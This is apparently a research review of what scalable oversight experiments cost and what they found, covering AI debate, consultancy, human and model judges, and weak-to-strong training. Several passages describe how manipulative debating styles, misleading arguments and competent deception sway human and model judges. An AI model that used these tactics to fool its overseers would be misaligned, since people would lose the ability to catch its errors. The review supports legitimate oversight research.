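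Researchers still have to pay for judges, the platform's fee, training and quality control. Prolific's fee is a third of participants' pay, which cost Imperial and colleagues another $540. Researchers also lose some of the data they pay for. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment on how mock jurors assign fault, 212 people on Prolific finished the task. The researchers paid but excluded four who failed both attention checks, and rejected nine who showed signs of using AI despite a ban. Such cheating would be especially harmful in a debate experiment, which depends on the verdict coming from a human.

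### Arguments from hired writers

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used this design without a language model in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 14 experienced writers on the freelancing site Upwork and gave them stories and questions from a draft of QuALITY. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned $18 per story plus a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The bonus was 10 cents for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Pay averaged about $21 an hour.

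The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds for each question. They could look at the story but didn't have time to read all of it. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right, so a worker with 65% accuracy who used the full 90 seconds earned $16.40 an hour. Some questions came with arguments and quotations, some with only quotations, and some with neither.

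| What the judge could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story | 63% to 70% |
| Story and quotations | 72% to 74% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 68% to 72% |

The ranges cover three sets of questions that differ in how the researchers selected the wrong answer. Quotations helped, but adding arguments to them did not. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments may have been of little use because the two writers could not see each other's cases and so could not point out each other's mistakes. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

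Quality control took a good deal of effort. The researchers paid 400 workers $2 each to take a reading test and another $1 to each of the 249 who passed, about $1,050 in total. Roughly one task in ten was a "catch trial" with an obvious answer, and workers who did badly on these lost access to the remaining tasks. Only 6% lost access, which suggests that most of the judges made an honest effort.

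In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried to fix the main weaknesses of the earlier experiment. New writers, paid about $20 an hour, replied to the existing arguments. The judges were freelancers instead of Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers hired 32 of 144 applicants for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer.

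Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading both the arguments and the replies. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only when judges were at least 75% sure. The figures fell to 66.7% and 64.7% because judges declined to answer more often. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing probably doesn't explain the result.

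The New York debate study got a better result a year later, but it compared debate with consultancy, and its judges couldn't open the story. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, and their baseline was harder to improve on because judges who saw no arguments still had the story and some well-chosen quotations.

### What this would have cost before 2022

The single-turn experiment needed nothing that was unavailable in 2016, so it is useful evidence about cost. Its published dataset has 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions, which cost about $5,600 at the writers' average earnings. If three workers judged every question in each of the three conditions, as the design implies, there were about 13,200 judgments. At 43 cents each plus Mechanical Turk's 20% fee, they cost about $6,800. The total, excluding pilots and qualification tests, is roughly $12,400, which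 is within Zaghouani's range for a standard research grant.

A group working in 2016 would also have had to pay for the questions, and 1,472 of them at QuALITY's price of $9.10 each would have cost another $13,400. But a first experiment could have used only 400 questions. With two conditions and three judges per question in each condition, the questions, arguments and judgments would have cost about $6,400 in total. Wages for online work were probably no higher in 2016 than in 2022, so a professor with an ordinary grant could have paid for this experiment.

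It is less clear whether the money would have been well spent. The experiment was cheap because the arguments were short, the judges were quick and nobody could ask questions, but any of these might explain why debate didn't help. Researchers who got a null result in 2016 would have learned that one simple form of debate didn't work. To find out why, they would have needed longer, more interactive debates, which without language models meant paying live debaters again. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of the simplest experiments with human judges, but a stronger one for the lack of follow-ups.

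### Arguments from language models

Language models have made live debaters almost free. In the student essay *Social Scientists in the Quest for AI Alignment*, Motmans points out that any social scientist can now use a capable model instead of using domain experts as debaters, which the essay calls "both expensive and inefficient". A judge can also question model debaters at any time, without anyone arranging a meeting.

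In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset that already had expert-verified answers. The judges, recruited on Prolific, either accepted mainstream scientific views of the disease or were skeptical of them. They gave an opinion on a claim, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and then answered again.

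| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Debate, skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, skeptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges' final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For skeptics, the difference was about five points and wasn't statistically significant.

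Finding suitable judges was a large part of the cost. The researchers surveyed 650 people about their beliefs, which cost $1,973 including fees, and kept 68 of them as judges. The 896 judging sessions lasted about 11 minutes each. If the judges earned the same $16 an hour as in the survey, the sessions cost about $3,500 with fees, for a total of about $5,500.

The comparison is flawed because the debates had better judges, who had also had some practice. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. For the debates, the researchers then picked 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges started both sets of sessions with similar accuracy, so the selected judges don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at learning from an argument. Assigning judges to debate or consultancy at random would have avoided the problem at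 little or no extra cost.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned different people to each condition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 200 debates in advance about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers kept judgments from 507 people on Prolific. In the debate conditions, each person read only one debate.

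In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise in the debate condition was statistically significant, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. The researchers had balanced the judges' beliefs so that about half should have started with the right answer, and a group that happens to start well below half will tend to move back up towards half whatever it reads. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. After reading the debate but before the discussion, their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Average accuracy across the three groups rose from about 48% to about 58%. This is still encouraging, and it agrees with *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which debates between language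 models also helped human judges.

Carro and colleagues also got more out of judgments they had already paid for by combining several judges' answers and giving more weight to the confident ones. This raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussions required two to four people and a coordinator to be online together, but they did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterward.

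The researchers were mostly at universities in Argentina and Europe. A Brazilian research center and a fellowship-style program called Kairos Pathfinder funded the work, and a prize from a Swiss AI safety event supplied credits for using Anthropic's models. So by 2026, a group without the backing of a large laboratory could run five experiments with human judges. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and saved money by not having experts in the relevant fields verify them.

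### What $2,500 can and can't show

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wanted to know whether a debater can win by style alone. The researchers, all at Brown University, used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style:

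| Style | What the debater did | Shift toward that debater | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Relied on the judge's attachment to the first information given | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
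| Verbosity | Argued at greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The researchers collected 400 submissions on Prolific, one debate per person. They paid each person $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for naming the culprit. They excluded 31 people who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369. Including Prolific's one-third fee, the participants cost about $2,500.

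That was enough to show that manipulative style works in general, but not that any particular style does. The estimates for the four styles are all close to the overall one, but only a fraction of the judges saw each style, so every interval includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift for each style, Liu and colleagues would have needed about 1,400 participants, at a cost of about $9,000. Correcting for testing four styles would have raised that to about 2,000 participants and nearly $13,000. Identifying the most effective style would cost far more, because the estimates differ by at most four points.

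Platforms can supply samples that large. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers recruited nearly 7,000 people on Prolific to talk with human or AI persuaders. They chose the sample size based on platform, time and budget limits, aiming for about 1,000 conversations in each condition with human persuaders. With 1,000 independent judgments per group, a debate experiment could detect a difference of about six percentage points.

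The Brown experiment also has weaknesses that have little to do with the number of judges. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models toward the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates selected for being manipulative, and an ordinary debater who uses jargon might gain less. But a debater trained to win might find tricks that work better than these four.

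Using only four stories is a more serious limit. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an effect of speaking order. But the truthful side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier to solve. Settling this would require running each story in both orders, not just adding judges.

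Among judges who read a manipulated debate, only 30% correctly said afterward which side the manipulation was on. Those judges chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This may mean that spotting manipulation protects people from it, or that people look for faults in the side they've already rejected.

### Paying for more careful judgment

Recchia and colleagues ran one experiment with quick judgments and another with much slower, better-paid ones. Both used questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects because most people know very little about them. In both experiments, the AI model's original answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

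In the quick experiment, 192 people on Prolific each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. They earned £18.16 each, about £3,500 in total, or £4,600 with a one-third fee. A typical participant spent 18 minutes on a tutorial, 29 minutes on the questions and 18 minutes on reasoning tests, so less than half of the paid time was spent judging the AI's answers.

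Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model, but they would have done better by accepting its original answers. Half of them first read arguments the model wrote for both answers. This didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an unplanned analysis it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both, so some crowdworkers did real checking. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

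The researchers suspected that seven minutes per question might be too little, that some Prolific participants weren't very committed, and that people needed outside sources to check the model's claims. For a slower experiment, they hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, all of whom had done well on a short version of the task. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online, for a total of roughly 1,700 hours across the group. The freelancers recorded their screens while they worked.

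Every participant saw an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check the answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. The researchers preferred this to a free conversation because GPT-3.5 had sometimes changed its answer while talking to participants, which made it hard to say what the participants were supposed to correct.

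The pay was far higher than in any of the other experiments. Participants earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48. The first 67 could earn another $100 by explaining their reasoning. The remaining 39 received an extra $20 and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. Given their accuracy, participants earned between $109,000 and $116,000 in total, excluding any fees and the cost of the experts who helped write and check the questions. Open Philanthropy funded the research.

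The lists of questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. The experiment was large enough, given the spread in participants' scores, to make a benefit of more than about one percentage point unlikely for these 48 questions. But experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have worked. In the published version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues say their null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

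More worryingly, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. This was true even of those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and a participant who verifies those may then trust the conclusion too.

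Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as the 106 people who had seen them, but their scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of the 106 were clustered around the model's own 75%, as we would expect if most people usually accepted its answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answers made anyone less accurate, but the result suggests that the choice of judge can matter a great deal.

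### Strangers in place of trained overseers

The price of a judgment varied about fiftyfold:

| Experiment | Judges | Judgments | Judges' pay per judgment, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 194 | About 13,200 | About $0.43 |
| Recchia and colleagues, Prolific | 192 | 768 | About £4.50 |
| Rahman and colleagues, including the survey | 68 | 896 | About $4.60 |
| Liu and colleagues | 400 | 400 | About $4.80 |
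| Recchia and colleagues, Upwork | 106 | 5,088 | About $22 |

Paying judges more didn't reliably produce a better result for the protocol. The most expensive and the cheapest judgments both led to null results, and the clearest benefits from debate came from ordinary Prolific participants. The tasks and the AI's role differed too much for these results to show whether paying judges well helps, but they do show that higher pay and more time don't guarantee that judges will catch a model's errors.

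Crowdworkers, like the supervisors in the scalable oversight problem, know less than the system they are judging, so a stranger who has never heard of Lojban is a good choice in that respect. But strangers may also be hurried, new to the task and not very interested in the outcome, which are problems a company that depended on human oversight would try to avoid. When crowdworkers fail to catch an error, researchers often can't tell whether the method failed or the judge didn't try very hard.

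Practice alone probably wouldn't help workers much in the simplest tasks. In the single-turn experiment, workers learned after each question whether they had been right, but their accuracy rose by only about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. Training might do more. Liu and colleagues found that judges who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who gave explanations. If attention to evidence causes the difference, researchers could teach it. But the judges who mentioned evidence may have been more careful to begin with, or may have read stories in which the physical evidence was more revealing.

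None of these experiments gave the same debates to crowdworkers and trained judges, so they can't show how well one group can substitute for the other. This comparison would be fairly cheap with stored debates. Suppose 350 crowdworkers judge one debate each, and 25 people receive five hours of paid training and then judge about 30 debates each. At $20 an hour for the trained judges and the Brown experiment's prices for the crowdworkers, the comparison would cost less than $10,000.

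## Language models as judges

Once language models can argue both sides of a debate, a researcher can also use one as the judge. To simulate a human supervisor's ignorance, the researcher handicaps the judge, which may be a weaker model than the debaters or an equally strong one that can't see the text they are arguing about. The researcher sends the judge the question, the possible answers, the transcript and instructions, and it returns the letter of one answer, sometimes with a probability. A program then checks the letter against the answer key.

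A model judge responds to what the debaters write, whereas a scripted teacher works from the true reward. The model judge also keeps no memory between calls, so researchers can ask it the same question in every version of the experiment. Researchers commonly randomize the order of the answers, or ask twice with the order reversed, because many models favor answers in a particular position.

### What a verdict costs

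Two studies from 2023 provided early evidence for model judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers. It agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) published *AlpacaFarm*, a set of tools for developing RLHF methods with simulated feedback, and reported that feedback from language models was about 50 times cheaper than feedback from crowdworkers. Both studies used ordinary requests, where people can usually tell which answer they prefer, so they don't show that the same misleading arguments fool both people and models.

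Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested how consistent model judges are and reported the cost. Four models gave about 500,000 verdicts on chatbot answers for roughly $5,000, and two pilot studies produced 3,700 verdicts for $33. Both work out to about a cent per verdict.

A simple three-round debate between models takes seven calls, six for arguments and one for the verdict, so at a cent per call it costs about seven cents. A live debate between people costs about $50, according to the estimate for the New York debate study. An experiment comparing debate with direct answers could detect a five-point rise with 1,470 judgments per group. It would cost about $120 with models in every role, compared with $14,700 for human judges.

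These figures are rough, because a debater that reads a whole story costs more per call. Some experiments also generate many drafts of each argument and keep the most persuasive. With 16 drafts and a rating for each, a debate takes 192 calls, or about $2 at the same price, before the judge reads anything. The arguments then cost far more than the verdict, as they did when people played the debaters.

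Model verdicts are so cheap that an experiment can be limited by the number of available questions rather than by its budget. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 61% takes about 37,500 independent judgments per group. At seven cents for a debate and one cent for a direct answer, the two groups would cost only about $3,000 in total, but QuALITY has just 6,737 questions, and asking the same question again doesn't provide an independent judgment.

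Prices are also falling quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Epoch's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases this estimate on five benchmarks since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That drop of about 750-fold is unusually steep, since a decline of 13-fold a year amounts to only about 47-fold over 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual decline at five- to tenfold a year.

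Researchers benefit fully from this trend when they use a weak judge, because they need a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper over time. They benefit less when choosing debaters if they always want the strongest model available.

### People and models on the same task

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used both human and model judges. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had read a science fiction story from QuALITY. They argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. The judges saw the debate but not the story. The main model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so it differed from the debaters only in what it had read.

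| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | Not tested |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over no help for both human and model judges. But its advantage over consultancy, the usual comparison, was 22 points for the model and only 10 for people, mainly because the model did so badly with a consultant. A study with only model judges would have ranked the methods correctly, but would have made debate's advantage over consultancy look more than twice as large as it was with human judges.

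For the human experiments, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation company, trained them and kept 21 as judges. The judges spent more than a thousand hours making 6,476 judgments, which would cost at least $20,000 at $20 an hour. Each story could appear only once, because a person who has judged one question about a story may remember the plot. That left only 200 usable questions for all the human experiments, and the main test used 47 of them.

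Using models as judges also let the team compare 20 versions of the debater in a tournament. There were 40 matches of 291 questions each, and the debaters played each match twice, swapping sides, for a total of about 23,000 debates. The human judges took at least nine minutes per judgment, so they would have needed about 3,600 hours to judge every debate once.

The tournament and related tests examined what happens when debaters get better at winning, a question that had worried Irving and Askell. As debaters became more persuasive, the model judge became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. Human judges were also less accurate with two of the weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

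### Nine tasks and no human judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models instead of human judges. They say they did so "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". This is direct evidence that the cost of human judges influenced the design of an oversight experiment, though the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, not at a university.

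One study used nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about five million calls to language models. At a cent each, the calls would cost $50,000, more than many university projects could spend. The study needed so many calls because it combined several protocols with four judges of different strengths, then repeated much of the work with different settings.

The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge questions with images.

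| Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text hidden from the judge (three tasks) | Better | Better, except with Gemma 7B |
| Knowledge, mathematics and logic, with no hidden text (five tasks) | Better | Worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, slightly better with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro |
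| Questions with images (one task) | Better | No clear difference |

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline, as Sudhir and colleagues argued. On the tasks with a hidden text, a judge that could read the text did better than one that read a debate about it. On the five tasks without a hidden text, the most relevant judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow the arguments, and they gained little or nothing from debate.

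Khan and colleagues had similarly found that debates between copies of GPT-4 on subjects such as those in MMLU didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2. In both studies, debate clearly helped only when the judge was missing information. This is discouraging if, as Jiang and colleagues argue, hiding a text from the judge is a poor imitation of a gap in ability.

But the result may be due more to the model judges than to debate itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepares models better for answering questions directly than for judging debates. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference to its accuracy or lowered it, but that is no reason to expect the same of people. Having people judge the same debates would help to separate the two explanations.

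Kenton and colleagues also tested what happens when the AI system chooses which side to argue, as it might in real use. On the tasks without hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges tended to believe the model whether it was right or wrong. When a second debater argued against the chosen answer, judges noticed wrong choices much more often but also rejected more right ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in training, where rewarding a model for convincing falsehoods would teach it to produce more of them.

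### Weak models as teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI went a step further and put a weak model in the place of the human supervisor during training. The experiment works like this:

1. A weak model learns a task from correct answers.
2. It labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
3. A strong model trains on those labels.
4. The researchers compare it with another copy of the strong model that trained on correct answers.

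If the strong model merely copied its teacher, it would end up no better than the weak one. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy that trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 18 of 30 points, or 60%. Burns and colleagues found that strong models usually did better than their weak teachers. With their best method, GPT-4 learned from a teacher of about GPT-2's ability and came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

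Such an experiment needs no human debaters, judges or labelers beyond those who made the original answer key, so computing is the main expense. But the weak model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated a weak model's errors, because future models will have learned so much about how people behave. A method that works with a weak model as the teacher could then fail with a human teacher.

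Khan and colleagues used the same measure for debate. They found that debate recovered about 60% of the gap between a judge without help and a judge with the whole story.

Models also let researchers vary the difference in ability between supervisor and system, which is hard to do with people. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, cited in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), examined how the chance of successful oversight depends on that difference. Researchers can also rerun Sudhir and colleagues' benchmark on new protocols without recruiting anyone.

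### Why verdicts vary

Researchers usually set a judge's "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick its most probable next word every time, so in principle the same input should produce the same verdict. Ayyagari tested this by running four judges from Google and Anthropic up to ten times on identical answers from ten chatbots. Between two runs, 0.13% to 9.7% of pairwise verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% changed. Its verdicts on most comparisons were the same in every run, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. That is roughly the rate expected if a judge gives one verdict 70% of the time and the other 30% (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42).

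Much of this noise averages out. The main judge's top five chatbots were the same in every run, although the top three or top five often changed between runs for two of the noisier judges. The limited number of prompts caused more uncertainty about the ranking of neighboring chatbots than rerunning the judge did. Changing the judge also made a considerable difference. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve of them held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

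Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and judges from at least two model families. At that minimum, each judgment takes ten verdicts instead of one and costs ten cents instead of one cent, which is still a fiftieth of the $5 that a human judgment of a debate might cost. The full study cost $5,000, while a single pass by one judge over all three benchmarks would have cost about $150. Ayyagari stopped one judge early on its last benchmark to limit the cost.

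The wording of the instructions can also affect a judge's verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked models whether AI agents had followed a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Some rewordings changed verdicts more often than repeating the original prompt did, by up to 9.1 percentage points. Depending on the model, between 18% and 43% of the changes were in clear-cut cases. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes from rewording. The tests needed a modest number of model calls, but three people had to check that each rewording kept the original meaning.

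### Errors that rerunning can't remove

Taking more verdicts from the same judge reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently. Khan and colleagues found that a majority vote of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts eliminated 19% of the judge's errors in debate but made it slightly less accurate in consultancy. Combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, eliminating well over half of their errors. Part of the reason may be that different people make different mistakes, while repeated runs of one model make many of the same ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the human votes also took confidence into account.

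The judge may also make the same mistakes as the system it is judging. If both learned the same false claim from similar training data, the judge may not catch it, and an honest debater built on the same model may not correct it. Judges can favor models from their own family, too. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest. In Ayyagari's study, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above a rival model from Alibaba on one benchmark, while all three Claude judges ranked the rival higher. Either result could have another cause; in Ayyagari's study, for instance, a length limit cut off some of the answers.

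The most important question for debate research is whether the same arguments persuade people and models, and Khan and colleagues found signs that they don't. Model judges' ratings implied that Claude 2.1 would win about 69% of its debates against GPT-3.5, yet human judges were about equally accurate whichever model played both debaters. Model judges also favored longer arguments, even poor ones, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Model judges tended to be overconfident, whereas people judging debates were underconfident.

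Letting the judge ask questions during the debate did not change human judges' accuracy but lowered that of model judges. Unlike the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study, the weaker AI models did not correct their judgments after reading debates. A researcher who had used only those models might have concluded that the debates were useless.

A more accurate model judge isn't necessarily a better substitute for a person. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on transcripts from the New York debate study. Training it on only the correct answers made it more accurate, while training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. A substitute for a human judge should make the mistakes that people make, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it does.

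### Screening before a human test

Researchers can still save a lot of money by trying many versions of a protocol on model judges and testing only the best ones on people. Testing 20 versions of debate with human judges, at $6,600 each, would cost $132,000. Screening them with models, at seven cents a debate and 1,470 debates per version, would cost about $2,000. Testing the best two on people would bring the total to about $15,000, which is roughly the most that Zaghouani considers feasible on a standard research grant.

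Before their main test, Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on seven smaller human experiments, partly to check debaters that had looked promising with model judges. These experiments took 2,362 human judgments, more than twice the 953 in the main test, so screening with model judges did not eliminate the cost of trial and error. They also had a model question the consultant in some conditions, so that a person only had to read the finished conversation and decide.

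Screening works only if model judges rank the versions roughly as people would. If they don't, the researcher may discard the version that helps people most and never find out. Similarly, choosing debaters by how well they persuade models may select tricks that work mainly on models. Testing a few versions that did badly in the screening with people would show whether people agree with the models' ranking, but it would require a few more human judgments.

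Another option is to correct the model's verdicts with a small human sample, as Christiano suggested correcting a cheap reward signal with occasional careful evaluations. The researcher gets model verdicts on every debate and human verdicts on a random subset, then adjusts the model's overall accuracy by the difference between the two on that subset. This saves money only if people and models usually agree. If both are right 70% of the time, the variance of a single human result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance of the difference between a human and a model result equals the share of debates on which they disagree. With very many model verdicts, a 10% disagreement rate would cut the number of human judgments needed by about half. At 21% there would be no saving, and at the 80% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for ordinary chatbot answers there would be almost none.

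Both approaches still need people, and some questions are entirely about human judges. Model verdicts can't show whether training or better pay makes human judges more careful, whether someone who already trusts the system will notice a good argument against it, or how attention holds up after hours of reading. Khan and colleagues found that inattention contributed to a quarter of their human judges' errors, even though those judges were trained and chosen partly for the quality of their explanations. Kenton and colleagues consider it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow arguments from AI systems far more capable than themselves.

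## Model access, funding and research skills as other explanations

Even if judges had worked for free, academics could have stayed out of scalable oversight research because they lacked a model worth supervising, a funder interested in the subject, or anyone who knew how to run experiments on people.

### Waiting for a model worth supervising

Cotra made the fullest case for the model explanation in 2021, in the essay that proposed sandwiching. She wanted experiments with models that can outdo their human supervisors, on tasks without a clear score. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, met only the first condition. It chose moves that top players might not recognize as good, but a computer can tell who won a game of Go, so nobody had to judge the moves.

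Health advice has no such score. Cotra thought OpenAI's GPT-3 might be able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit because it had learned from so much medical text, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to study the gap between what such a model could do and what people could get it to do.

According to Cotra, researchers had no access to models suited to this work until about 2019, and by then they had largely settled their research agendas. Those concerned about long-term risk had mostly worked on theory, on games and small simulated worlds, or on mainstream safety problems in machine learning. She thought that even in 2021 the work was possible mostly in industry laboratories. The closest example she knew of was OpenAI's summarization study. She also warned that models might still be too weak to debate or to help their evaluators much.

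The main public releases were:

| Date | What outside researchers could use |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The full version of GPT-2, free to download |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface, by invitation |
| June 2021 | GPT-J-6B, a smaller free model similar to GPT-3 |
| November 2021 | GPT-3 without a waiting list |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The model behind ChatGPT through the programming interface, and GPT-4 for some users |
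| July 2023 | GPT-4 for all paying users of the interface |

Model access alone evidently wasn't enough for academics to do scalable oversight research. From late 2019, any university could have repeated Ziegler and colleagues' experiment on writing style, which used a version of GPT-2 and 5,000 labels worth about $3,350 at $0.67 each. But readers can easily tell whether a story is cheerful, so the experiment has little to do with judges who struggle to evaluate what they are shown. GPT-2 also couldn't argue a case or give medical advice worth checking.

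Experiments began soon after models became able to argue. GPT-4-Turbo came out in November 2023, and by February 2024 Khan and colleagues had published their debate study using it. Bowman and colleagues had run their sandwiching experiment in 2022, but they used an Anthropic model that wasn't available to the public. The lack of suitable models is a convincing explanation for why experiments like these weren't done earlier, because no amount of money would have bought such a model in 2017.

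The model-access explanation doesn't apply to debates between people. Irving and Askell proposed such debates in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* so that the limits of machine learning would not hold the research back. The first university experiments with human judges didn't depend on the new models either. Parrish and colleagues hired writers to make the arguments in 2022, and the debaters in the New York debate study were people.

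Better models may still have mattered by making the question seem urgent. A psychologist in 2017 could reasonably have doubted that machines would soon argue with people, but that doubt was hard to maintain after ChatGPT. This is an inference from the timing, though it would explain why academics began experiments in 2022 that they could have run years earlier.

### What the grants paid for

If participants' pay was the main obstacle, grants large enough to cover it should have led to many more human experiments. Three large programs allow a partial test.

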